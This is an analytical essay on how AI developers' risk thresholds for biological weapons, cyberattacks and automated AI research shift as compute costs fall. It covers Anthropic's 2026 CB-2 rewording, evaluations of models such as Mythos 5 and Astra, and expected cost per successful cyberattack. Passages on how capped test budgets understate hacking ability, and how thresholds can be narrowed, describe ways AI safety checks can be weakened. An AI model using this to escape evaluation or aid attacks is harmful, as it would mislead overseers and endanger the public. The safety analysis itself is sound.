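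The fourth company may not have broken any of its own rules. It may have no framework, or it may have underestimated what others could do with its model. The Forum warns of the first possibility, noting that irresponsible actors can shift the baseline for everyone. Meta, which has published model weights, tries to guard against the second. Before release, it trains the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most that outsiders could get out of it. An error in that estimate would also affect other developers that use a moving baseline.

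Competitor clauses offer less protection when a rival releases an open-weight model than when a careless rival runs its own model. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, so almost any safeguard would keep that promise. Of OpenAI's three conditions, only the judgement about overall risk would then limit how far it could relax its safeguards.

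Such releases may be routine. If open models that run on home computers trail the frontier by a year or less, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, then on Microsoft's baseline a newly dangerous ability would stop counting as uplift within about a year. OpenAI expects this shift in cyber. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited period to strengthen defences before advanced offensive abilities "become widely available". After that period, the cyber threshold of a developer with a moving baseline could stop applying to models that crossed it a few months earlier, just as attacks with those abilities become common.

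## Anthropic's 2026 change to its threshold for novel weapons

A baseline describes what an attacker could do without the model. Thresholds also describe the attacker, by money, skill or both, and what that description covers can change too. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns known weapons in the hands of people with a basic technical background. The higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons and well-funded teams. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, two weeks before it published its assessment of a model that came close to reaching it.

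### Three versions of the wording

CB-2 began as CBRN-4, a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", such as by designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes or greatly lowering technical barriers. An appendix gave a narrower working definition, under which the model had to enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

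In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer mentioned states. The threshold now covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic also removed the appendix, so the policy no longer explained what counted as significant help or moderate resources. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the threshold's wording in April.

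Under version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

According to the footnotes, a well-resourced team might be a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from "recent PhD's from top-tier international programs", and the small number of specialists might be "hundreds". "Otherwise" means, for example, having access "only to the best AI models as of 2023", a fixed baseline of the kind discussed in the section on the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has the same text and footnotes.

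| Version | Threat actor | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Substantially improve its weapons development | Not specified |
| February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | Significantly help them make and use weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

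Compared with the February version, the May version requires a more capable model but also covers less harmful weapons. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would meet the May wording but not the February one.

### From money to scarce expertise

The cost model in the first section assumed that an actor can buy whatever skill it needs. A team with millions of dollars may still be unable to, because a leading specialist may refuse at any price, and each one the team approaches might go to the police. C_0, the cost without the AI model, is then effectively infinite for this team. An AI model that does the specialist's work reduces the cost to a sum the team can pay, and the May wording is aimed at such models.

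A threshold based on money changes meaning over time because the same sum buys more each year. At the rates given earlier, $1 million will buy about 3.3 times as much chip performance in three years. If the cost of a fixed level of ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, the same money will buy about 2,200 times as much AI work of that quality after three years. If the cost falls at Zhu's slower rate of 40% a year, it will buy about 4.6 times as much. "Moderately resourced" is even harder to apply consistently, because it has no figure and each assessor has to decide what "moderately" means that year.

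The number of leading specialists changes much more slowly, because training one takes many years. If there were 300 and their number grew by 5% a year, there would be about 350 after three years. But the threshold depends on the work that only these specialists can do, and better tools can quickly reduce that work.

Suppose a project has five steps that only about 300 specialists can do. A model can do three of them, so it is below the threshold. Later, new laboratory software that doesn't use AI lets any recent PhD do the other two. The model hasn't changed, but a team of recent PhDs can now finish the project with it, so it meets the threshold. If the software had let recent PhDs do all five steps, they wouldn't need the model, so no model could meet the threshold, even though far more people could carry out the project.

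The 2023 footnote excludes later AI from this comparison. Even if a rival's model had made the five steps easy, they would still count as specialist work, and any model that could do all five would meet the threshold. The word "currently" may conflict with this, because it is unclear whether the threshold still applies once AI has removed the shortage of expertise and something else, such as equipment, has become the main barrier.

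A team also needs no specialist if one developer's model can do three of the steps and a rival's can do the other two. Yet each developer could report that its own model is below the threshold. This resembles risk creep, and a threshold based on a number of experts does no more to prevent it than one based on a budget.

The new unit keeps its meaning better when prices fall, but not when tools improve. It still seems the better choice for this danger, because money probably isn't what stops a well-funded team, and because the unit partly accounts for the risk that a recruit will reveal the project. However, outsiders will find the unit hard to check, because nobody keeps a register of the people who could do this work, and "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900.

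### Skill in CB-1, resources at Google DeepMind

CB-1 has depended on attackers' skill from the start. It currently covers models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In the 2025 version, Anthropic assumed that these people had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at first. Because funding is assumed, falling prices have little effect on who counts as an attacker.

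The content of a science degree changes slowly, so this description should stay fairly stable. It also covers a very large group of people. CB-1 is a threshold for adding many new attackers, whereas CB-2 concerns a few teams that already have money and training but lack one kind of person.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework instead classed actors by their resources, setting the critical level for these weapons by the help a model gives to actors with low to medium resources. Falling prices affect this threshold more than either of Anthropic's, even though it includes no sum of money. When a project that only a rich organisation could afford becomes affordable to a medium-sized one, a model that helps with it can reach Google's threshold without any change in the model or in anyone's skill. Under Anthropic's CB-2, the same fall in price would make no difference as long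 as the team still needed the specialist.

### Mythos 5 and the models after it

Anthropic first used the new wording on May 28, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had stayed below the earlier version of CB-2 because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall, so Anthropic ran only automated tests on it and relied on the earlier result for Mythos Preview.

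Anthropic couldn't do the same for Claude Mythos 5, which was more capable than Mythos Preview. It released the model in June 2026 in two forms with identical weights. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. For the biological trial, Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. In a chemical trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Outside experts graded the results.

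In the June card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It found the model too weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expertise, though it thought such replacement "may now be possible in a few areas". It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

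Anthropic therefore judged that the model could help a team that already had experts but could not yet replace a missing expert. The May wording covers only replacement, so a model can help a great deal and remain below the threshold.

The classification had a limited effect on Mythos 5's safeguards, because Anthropic did much of what it plans for a model above CB-2 anyway. For such a model, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic added classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) to Fable 5 to restrict access to advanced biological research, and it began a programme that gives vetted researchers access to the restricted abilities.

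Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model above CB-2 protect it well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This is roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic kept its existing level of security for Mythos 5. It wrote that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unguarded biological abilities, but it did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

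Anthropic doesn't promise to unilaterally follow its recommendations for the whole industry, so a finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 might not have led the company to change its security. But the finding would have put on record that Anthropic was running a model with weaker protection than it recommends for models of that kind.

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about later models. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It also judged Mythos 5.1, released on September 1 with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 followed later that month and does not reach CB-2 either, according to Anthropic's summary of its risk evaluations.

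### Testing for a world-leading specialist

An ideal trial of CB-2 would compare a team that has the model with a team that has one of the few hundred specialists. Few of these specialists are likely to be available, and Anthropic's biological and chemical trials used weaker comparisons. An automated test in which a model studies a small set of measurements and then designs RNA sequences comes closest to a comparison with top people. Dyno Therapeutics has given this task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

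*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 result, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. But it faults the evidence for depending heavily on the subjective judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten experts in all and only three for chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic did not ask outside organisations to check its biological and chemical findings, although it did so for other risks.

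The review also estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources on the RNA task, and says the model would probably have scored higher with more. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of tool use, access to a graphics processor and one million tokens, which cost $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. The review puts a scientist's wages in this field at about $150 to $250 an hour, so a person's time on the task was worth $300 to $750.

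A token limit also becomes less realistic as prices fall. If tokens get 40% cheaper in a year, the million tokens will cost $30, while a scientist's time will cost at least as much as before. A team with $1 million could already buy 20,000 times the test's allowance. More tokens may not help a model that lacks good ideas, which is the weakness Anthropic reports. Repeating the test with ten and a hundred times the allowance would be an easy way to check, and the review recommends publishing how the score changes.

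### Would the earlier wording have given another answer?

Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold can only be inferred. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" with weapons of the most destructive kind. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", which is hard to distinguish from significant help. The February text gave moderately resourced teams only as an example, so it didn't exclude well-resourced ones.

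The main reason to doubt that the February wording would have covered Mythos 5 is the scale of harm it required. The weapon had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while Anthropic's finding about expert teams refers only to novel biological weapons. The company could have argued that the model's help didn't extend to weapons that destructive. Without that argument, the February wording would probably have covered the model.

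The March 2025 version is harder to apply because its two definitions support different conclusions. Its summary counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way to cross the threshold, which fits what Anthropic found. Its appendix required the model to enable entry-level PhDs to approximate a world-class state team, and a model that is weak at ideas and at recovering from errors would probably fail that test. But the 2025 policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so a "much less clear" judgement would have been difficult to defend.

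Anthropic applied a similar rule to CB-1 in the June card. It wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did. It was also unsure about CB-2, but it classified the model as below that threshold and added precautions.

### Clarification or weakening

Anthropic has described the change in two ways. In the policy's changelog and on its updates page, Anthropic (2026) says that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 card, it calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and adds that the reasons past models did not cross the old threshold would also show that they don't cross the new one.

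If that claim is true, every model below the old threshold is also below the new one. But the claim doesn't imply that a model below the new threshold would have been below the old one, which is the case that matters for Mythos 5.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on system cards, objected to the change within days of the Opus 4.8 release. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, he says the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass and that the change weakens the policy. He argues that the lack of a top specialist is only one of many barriers that together protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-rate virologists. He also doubts that a model must help with the whole project to be dangerous. He does not claim that Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold, and he can see why Anthropic might take its position. He also thinks it is less than candid to call the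 change a "clarification" rather than a "revision".

Another commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, likewise calls the change "a revision that raises the bar". It also questions whether Anthropic should have skipped new expert tests when it had just rewritten the threshold. This second point seems weaker. Mythos Preview's poor scientific judgement kept it below the old threshold, and a model with that flaw can't replace a leading scientist either.

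The May version isn't quite "strictly harder" to meet, because Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm. The 2025 appendix also supports Anthropic's account more than its critics allow. It described a model raising recent PhDs to the level of a world-class team, which is close to what the May version describes. The 2025 wording was more demanding in one respect, since the model had to make up for a whole team's shortcomings rather than one missing specialist. Anthropic could fairly say that it returned to an older idea after three months of looser wording.

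Mowshowitz's argument about other barriers is stronger, because the May wording leaves out teams that already have a specialist. How much this matters depends on how many well-funded teams lack only a specialist. To use invented figures, suppose five programmes have a specialist and a model raises each one's yearly chance of success from 2% to 6%. This adds 0.2 expected successes a year. If another 200 teams lack only a specialist, and a model that could replace one raises each team's chance from zero to 2%, this adds 4 expected successes a year, twenty times as many.

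On those figures, Anthropic is right to worry most about replacement. If there were only ten such teams, the two effects would be equal. With 200 teams, the smaller effect still adds one catastrophe every five years, which the new wording excludes.

The timing also makes the change look worse. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in-house before releasing it on June 9, so it presumably knew a good deal about the model's abilities when it changed the threshold on May 26. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold. A developer learns what is wrong with a definition by applying it to a difficult case, and Anthropic published the old and new texts side by side two days after the change. But it could have avoided much of the suspicion by assessing Mythos 5 under both versions, or by keeping "significantly help" as a separate, lower threshold.

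## Cyber thresholds and the price of a successful attack

OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds cover only what the model can do. Unlike Anthropic's CB-2, which describes an attacking team and the specialist it lacks, they don't describe an attacker, so they specify neither a budget nor a level of skill.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (systems with sensible protections), or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system or damage it). It also reaches Critical if it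 can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

### A bottleneck is a cost

The harm that OpenAI lists for the High threshold is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, and that volume depends on the price of each attack. For example, a criminal gang with $100,000 could afford ten break-ins if it paid people $10,000 for each one. If a model did the same work for $500, the gang could afford 200.

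If the model can do the work only for $50,000, it has automated the operation, which is one of OpenAI's two examples, but the gang would still hire people, so the bottleneck remains. OpenAI gives no price at which automation starts to count. If the cost of this ability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman found for test questions, a successor model will do the job for less than $10,000 after about seven and a half months. At the 40% annual fall that Zhu measured for token prices, reaching that price will take a little over three years.

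The word "existing" could narrow the threshold over time because it isn't tied to a date, unlike the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biological threshold. Once models on general sale have removed a bottleneck, a new model of the same ability can't remove it again. OpenAI would probably still classify the new model as High, because it would still fit the threshold's two examples of automation.

### $20,000 or $50

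OpenAI's Critical threshold excludes human help but puts no limit on spending. Suppose one model can produce working exploits against a hardened system for $20,000 each, and another can do so for $50 each. Both meet the definition, but an attacker with $100,000 could get five exploits from the first model and 2,000 from the second. Even a student could afford an exploit from the second. OpenAI considers new kinds of cyber operation the most serious threat partly because they are "unpredictable and scarce", but exploits for unknown flaws would no longer be scarce at $50 each.

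*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic made about a thousand runs, for a total of just under $20,000, and couldn't have known in advance which one would succeed. The total is therefore the better estimate of the price of finding that flaw.

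The price is much lower for someone who would accept any flaw, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost about $500 on average, though the crash flaw was the most critical.

### Expected cost per success

Let c be the average cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. If attempts are independent, the attacker pays c for the first one and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. The expected cost E therefore satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

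E = c / p.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their hacking ability, has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this measure as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. An attacker motivated by money would compare the result with the expected takings. If the cost per success falls from $1,000 to $500, every victim expected to yield between $500 and $1,000 becomes profitable to attack.

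Better models can reduce c/p faster than cheaper tokens do. Anthropic gave two models the same set of known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 trials and Mythos Preview in 181, so the expected number of attempts per success fell from 125 to about 1.4. If an attempt cost the same with both models, a success became about 90 times cheaper in one generation. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* cautions that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections for the test and that nobody has independently replicated the result.

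### The 32-step network attack

AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

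At a constant price per attempt, the expected cost of a successful attack with Mythos Preview fell from 3.3 times that price in April to 1.7 times in May. At $100 per attempt, for example, the expected cost would be about $333 in April and $167 in May. The newer version was a later checkpoint of the same model, so the cost could halve without a new product or a price cut.

Ten attempts leave p very uncertain, however.

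| Version | Completed | 95% interval for p | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 3.3c (1.5c to 15c) |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 1.7c (1.1c to 3.8c) |

The intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and this suggests that the improvement was real. But these tests cannot establish the exact factor of two.

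The networks were also easier than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, there were no active defenders, and it paid no penalty for setting off alerts. On a defended network, attempts aren't independent, because a failure can reveal the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good. The chance of ever succeeding against that target is then

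p / (p + 0.5(1 − p)),

which is 46% when p is 30% and 75% when p is 60%. More money doesn't raise these figures, although the attacker can spend it on other targets.

### What testers spend

The cost of an attempt depends on when testers stop it. Their limits vary a great deal, even within one organisation.

| Test | Limit or spending |
|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, for tracking trends | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
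| AISI, short hacking tasks with a larger budget | 50 million tokens per attempt; about $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular, hacking tasks | 1,000 turns per attempt; from under $1 to nearly $100 |
| AISI, simulated networks | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Anthropic, search of OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs; under $20,000 in total |
| Anthropic, search of FFmpeg, a video library | Several hundred runs; about $10,000 in total |
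| Anthropic, exploit for a known Linux flaw | Less than a day; under $2,000 |

AISI chose its lowest limit, 2.5 million tokens, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do.

Testing a model with a small token budget can considerably understate its capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set was 12 hours as of May. The larger budget also makes progress look about 60% faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than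 older ones.

On these tasks, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget makes success six times as likely but is 25 times the size. A success therefore takes at most 40 million tokens on average with the smaller budget (2 million divided by 0.05), but could take up to 167 million with the larger one. An attacker who can choose any victim might do better with many short attempts.

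This calculation assumes that a short attempt has the same 5% chance of success against every target, but against some targets it has no chance. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million. On such a target, p is zero for a short attempt, so c/p is infinite however cheap the attempt is. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first falls and then rises as the token budget grows, because at some point the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

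The cheapest budget therefore depends on the attacker's aim, and the two OpenAI thresholds concern different aims. The High threshold concerns attacks in volume, for which the lowest point on the cost curve matters most. The Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, and an attacker may be willing to pay far more than that lowest cost for a single success.

### Ten times the budget, or a year later

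If an attempt succeeds under a capped budget, actors with more money can do at least as well. They can also repeat the attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

A failure is much less informative. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, an actor who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with 95% probability. This calculation covers only repeated attempts of the same length. An actor with ten times the budget could instead let each attempt run ten times as long, which might solve tasks that no number of short attempts would.

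Testers can narrow the uncertainty by checking whether results were still improving when the budget ran out. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On the 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high level. AISI had found in April that the earlier version was still improving at the same limit.

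A curve that levels off is some evidence that ten times the tokens wouldn't help much, at least with the same scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound. They also point out that the low end of the curve matters for safety because it indicates what an attacker with little money could do. On the hacking tasks they could solve, newer models used fewer tokens and succeeded more reliably, so the cost per attempt (c) fell and the probability of success (p) rose.

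The answer for the same actor a year later depends on which prices fall. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the money that buys one attempt today would buy ten of the same quality after about eleven months. If they fall 40% a year, that would take four and a half years. If the actor had to keep using the same model, it would take more than 30 years at Zhu's rate of 7% a year for models already on sale.

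A test at ten times an actor's present budget can roughly forecast what that actor will be able to do with a later, cheaper model. It forecasts less reliably what the actor will be able to do with the tested model itself, unless someone finds a better scaffold or the developer publishes the weights. If the limit is set in tokens, as AISI's is, the test shows what poorer and poorer attackers could do as prices fall.

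### Why OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Earlier models had reached only High. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Part of the evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws in a browser component, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 more recent flaws. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws.

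OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It found and exploited flaws in the operating system within 12 hours.

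The system card reports how long these attacks took, but not what they cost. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a job. If all 64 had run throughout the browser test, the total would have been about 2,600 agent-hours. A state or many criminal groups could presumably afford that, but the classification didn't depend on who could afford it.

The words "many" and "hardened" in the threshold were difficult to apply. Irregular tested Astra separately on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's two expert tests did involve hardened systems. It is unclear whether two systems count as "many",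 but both are widely used, and the flaws Irregular reported covered a broader range. Classifying Astra as Critical on this evidence was a cautious reading of the threshold.

Irregular estimated that, across its tests, a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. On a set of ten longer attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At an equal cost per attempt, that difference alone would cut the expected cost of a success, c/p, by slightly more than half. If the pattern on those ten attacks holds for the other tests, the rest of the saving would have to come from shorter attempts. The whole saving would disappear if Astra's price per token were about three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

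OpenAI mentioned Astra's token efficiency when it announced the decision, so the evidence included something close to cost. But neither condition for Critical refers to cost, and OpenAI did not report comparing the price of an attack with anyone's budget. Cost had a clearer role in the design of the safeguards. For each catastrophe it considered, such as an attack on industrial control systems, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort required, for both small and well-resourced operations.

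GPT-6.1 Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra. If it needed as many tokens per attempt and succeeded as often, each successful attack would also cost a tenth as much. OpenAI classifies both models as Critical.

### Cheaper defence

The same fall in price also helps defenders, and an attacker's cost depends partly on how many flaws they have left unrepaired. Suppose finding a usable flaw in a program costs $2,000, and cheaper models then halve the cost of searching. If defenders use the same models to repair half of the program's flaws, an attacker has to search about twice as long for each remaining one, which brings the cost back to about $2,000. If defenders repair the flaws that are easiest to find first, the attacker's cost will rise above $2,000.

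Drew Breunig, who writes about AI, drew a blunter conclusion from AISI's April results, which showed that models kept making progress as testers spent more. In a passage quoted in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), he argues that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. The warning is useful, but the two sides' spending isn't directly comparable. A defender has to look for every flaw because an attacker needs only one. However, one defender's search can protect everyone who uses the software, whereas rival attackers each pay for their own search. Defenders can also search new code before they release it.

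Repair is currently much slower than discovery. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on, so that maintainers wouldn't receive more than they could handle. In the example above, if maintainers repaired 1% of the flaws instead of half, the attacker's search cost would rise from $1,000 to only about $1,010. The checks may get quicker, since reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but maintainers still have to write the repairs and users have to install them.

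A published patch can help attackers for a while, because it draws attention to the flaw. The Linux exploit that cost Anthropic less than $2,000 used a known flaw. For an organisation that installs updates late, the harm from cheaper exploits of known flaws could outweigh the benefit of the patch.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, though attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release such models carelessly. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software many random inputs to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but defenders now rely on them. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because these models can write exploits as well as find crashes, which fuzzers can't do.

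Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. While such limits hold, defenders pay the ordinary price for the model's help, and attackers pay that price plus the cost of getting around its safeguards. That advantage lasts only until an equally capable open-weight model appears, perhaps within a year.

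An attack that costs $2,000 can be more dangerous in the month after a model's release than two years later, when defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can find. It can also become more dangerous over time if attackers multiply while repairs lag. AISI's tests in April and May couldn't measure either change because nobody was defending the simulated networks. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would make the cost of a successful attack reflect improvements by both attackers and defenders.

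## AI research automated at a competitive cost

Developers' thresholds for automated AI research mainly concern how a developer uses its own models, whereas the thresholds for weapons and hacking concern people who might misuse a model. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains the most explicit cost condition in any developer's framework.

A model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors, so new abilities could arrive faster than the developer can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic's threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company assesses only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and their abilities easiest to measure. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews for AI research abilities to large-scale internal use, because this can also pose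 a risk.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google says it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Testers therefore don't have to guess how hard an outsider would work to get a model to automate AI research. Google can use records of how much AI has sped up its own work as evidence, in addition to test results.

### What counts as a competitive cost

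Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company can reach the threshold by meeting a cost test or a pace test. Its models meet the cost test if they could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar level for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google gives no figure, but "approximately comparable" suggests a ratio much closer to one than to five.

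Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year, so Anthropic's ceiling is $5 million. An AI system that can do all of the researcher's work for $20 million a year does not meet the threshold. The table shows how this result changes when only costs change.

| Change | Cost of the AI system | Cost of the researcher | Ratio | Within a factor of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $1 million | 20 | no |
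| Price per task falls fivefold | $4 million | $1 million | 4 | yes |
| Price per token falls fivefold, but each task takes five times as many tokens | $20 million | $1 million | 20 | no |
| Pay rises fourfold | $20 million | $4 million | 5 | just |
| Both costs include $4 million of computing for experiments | $24 million | $5 million | 4.8 | yes |

In the second row, the system crosses the threshold without gaining any new ability. How soon this happens depends on whether the price of a finished task is really falling. A drop from $20 million to $5 million would take about six and a half months at Roodman's 13-fold annual fall, and about two years and eight months at the 40% annual fall Zhu gives for token prices. Google's wording seems to require matching the researcher's own cost, which would take about 14 months at the faster rate and almost six years at the slower one.

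Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose a factor of five. One effect is that AI reaches the threshold before it becomes as cheap as people, which gives the company between seven and a half months and three years of warning at those two rates.

Rising pay raises the ceiling. If pay grew by 20% a year and the system's price didn't change, the system would cross the threshold after about seven and a half years. If the price also fell by 40% a year, the ratio of price to pay would halve each year, and the system would cross after two years. Pay could also fall if AI reduces the demand for researchers. If it fell to $700,000, the ceiling would be $3.5 million, and a system that costs $4 million would no longer meet the threshold, just as automation was taking hold.

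The last row of the table shows that the ratio depends on which expenses count. AI researchers use a lot of computing for experiments, and an AI system doing the same work would need it too. Adding this expense to both sides lowers the ratio from 20 to 4.8. Google's term "all-inclusive" suggests that such expenses count, while Anthropic's wording doesn't make this clear. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it would price its models at what customers pay or at what it costs to run them.

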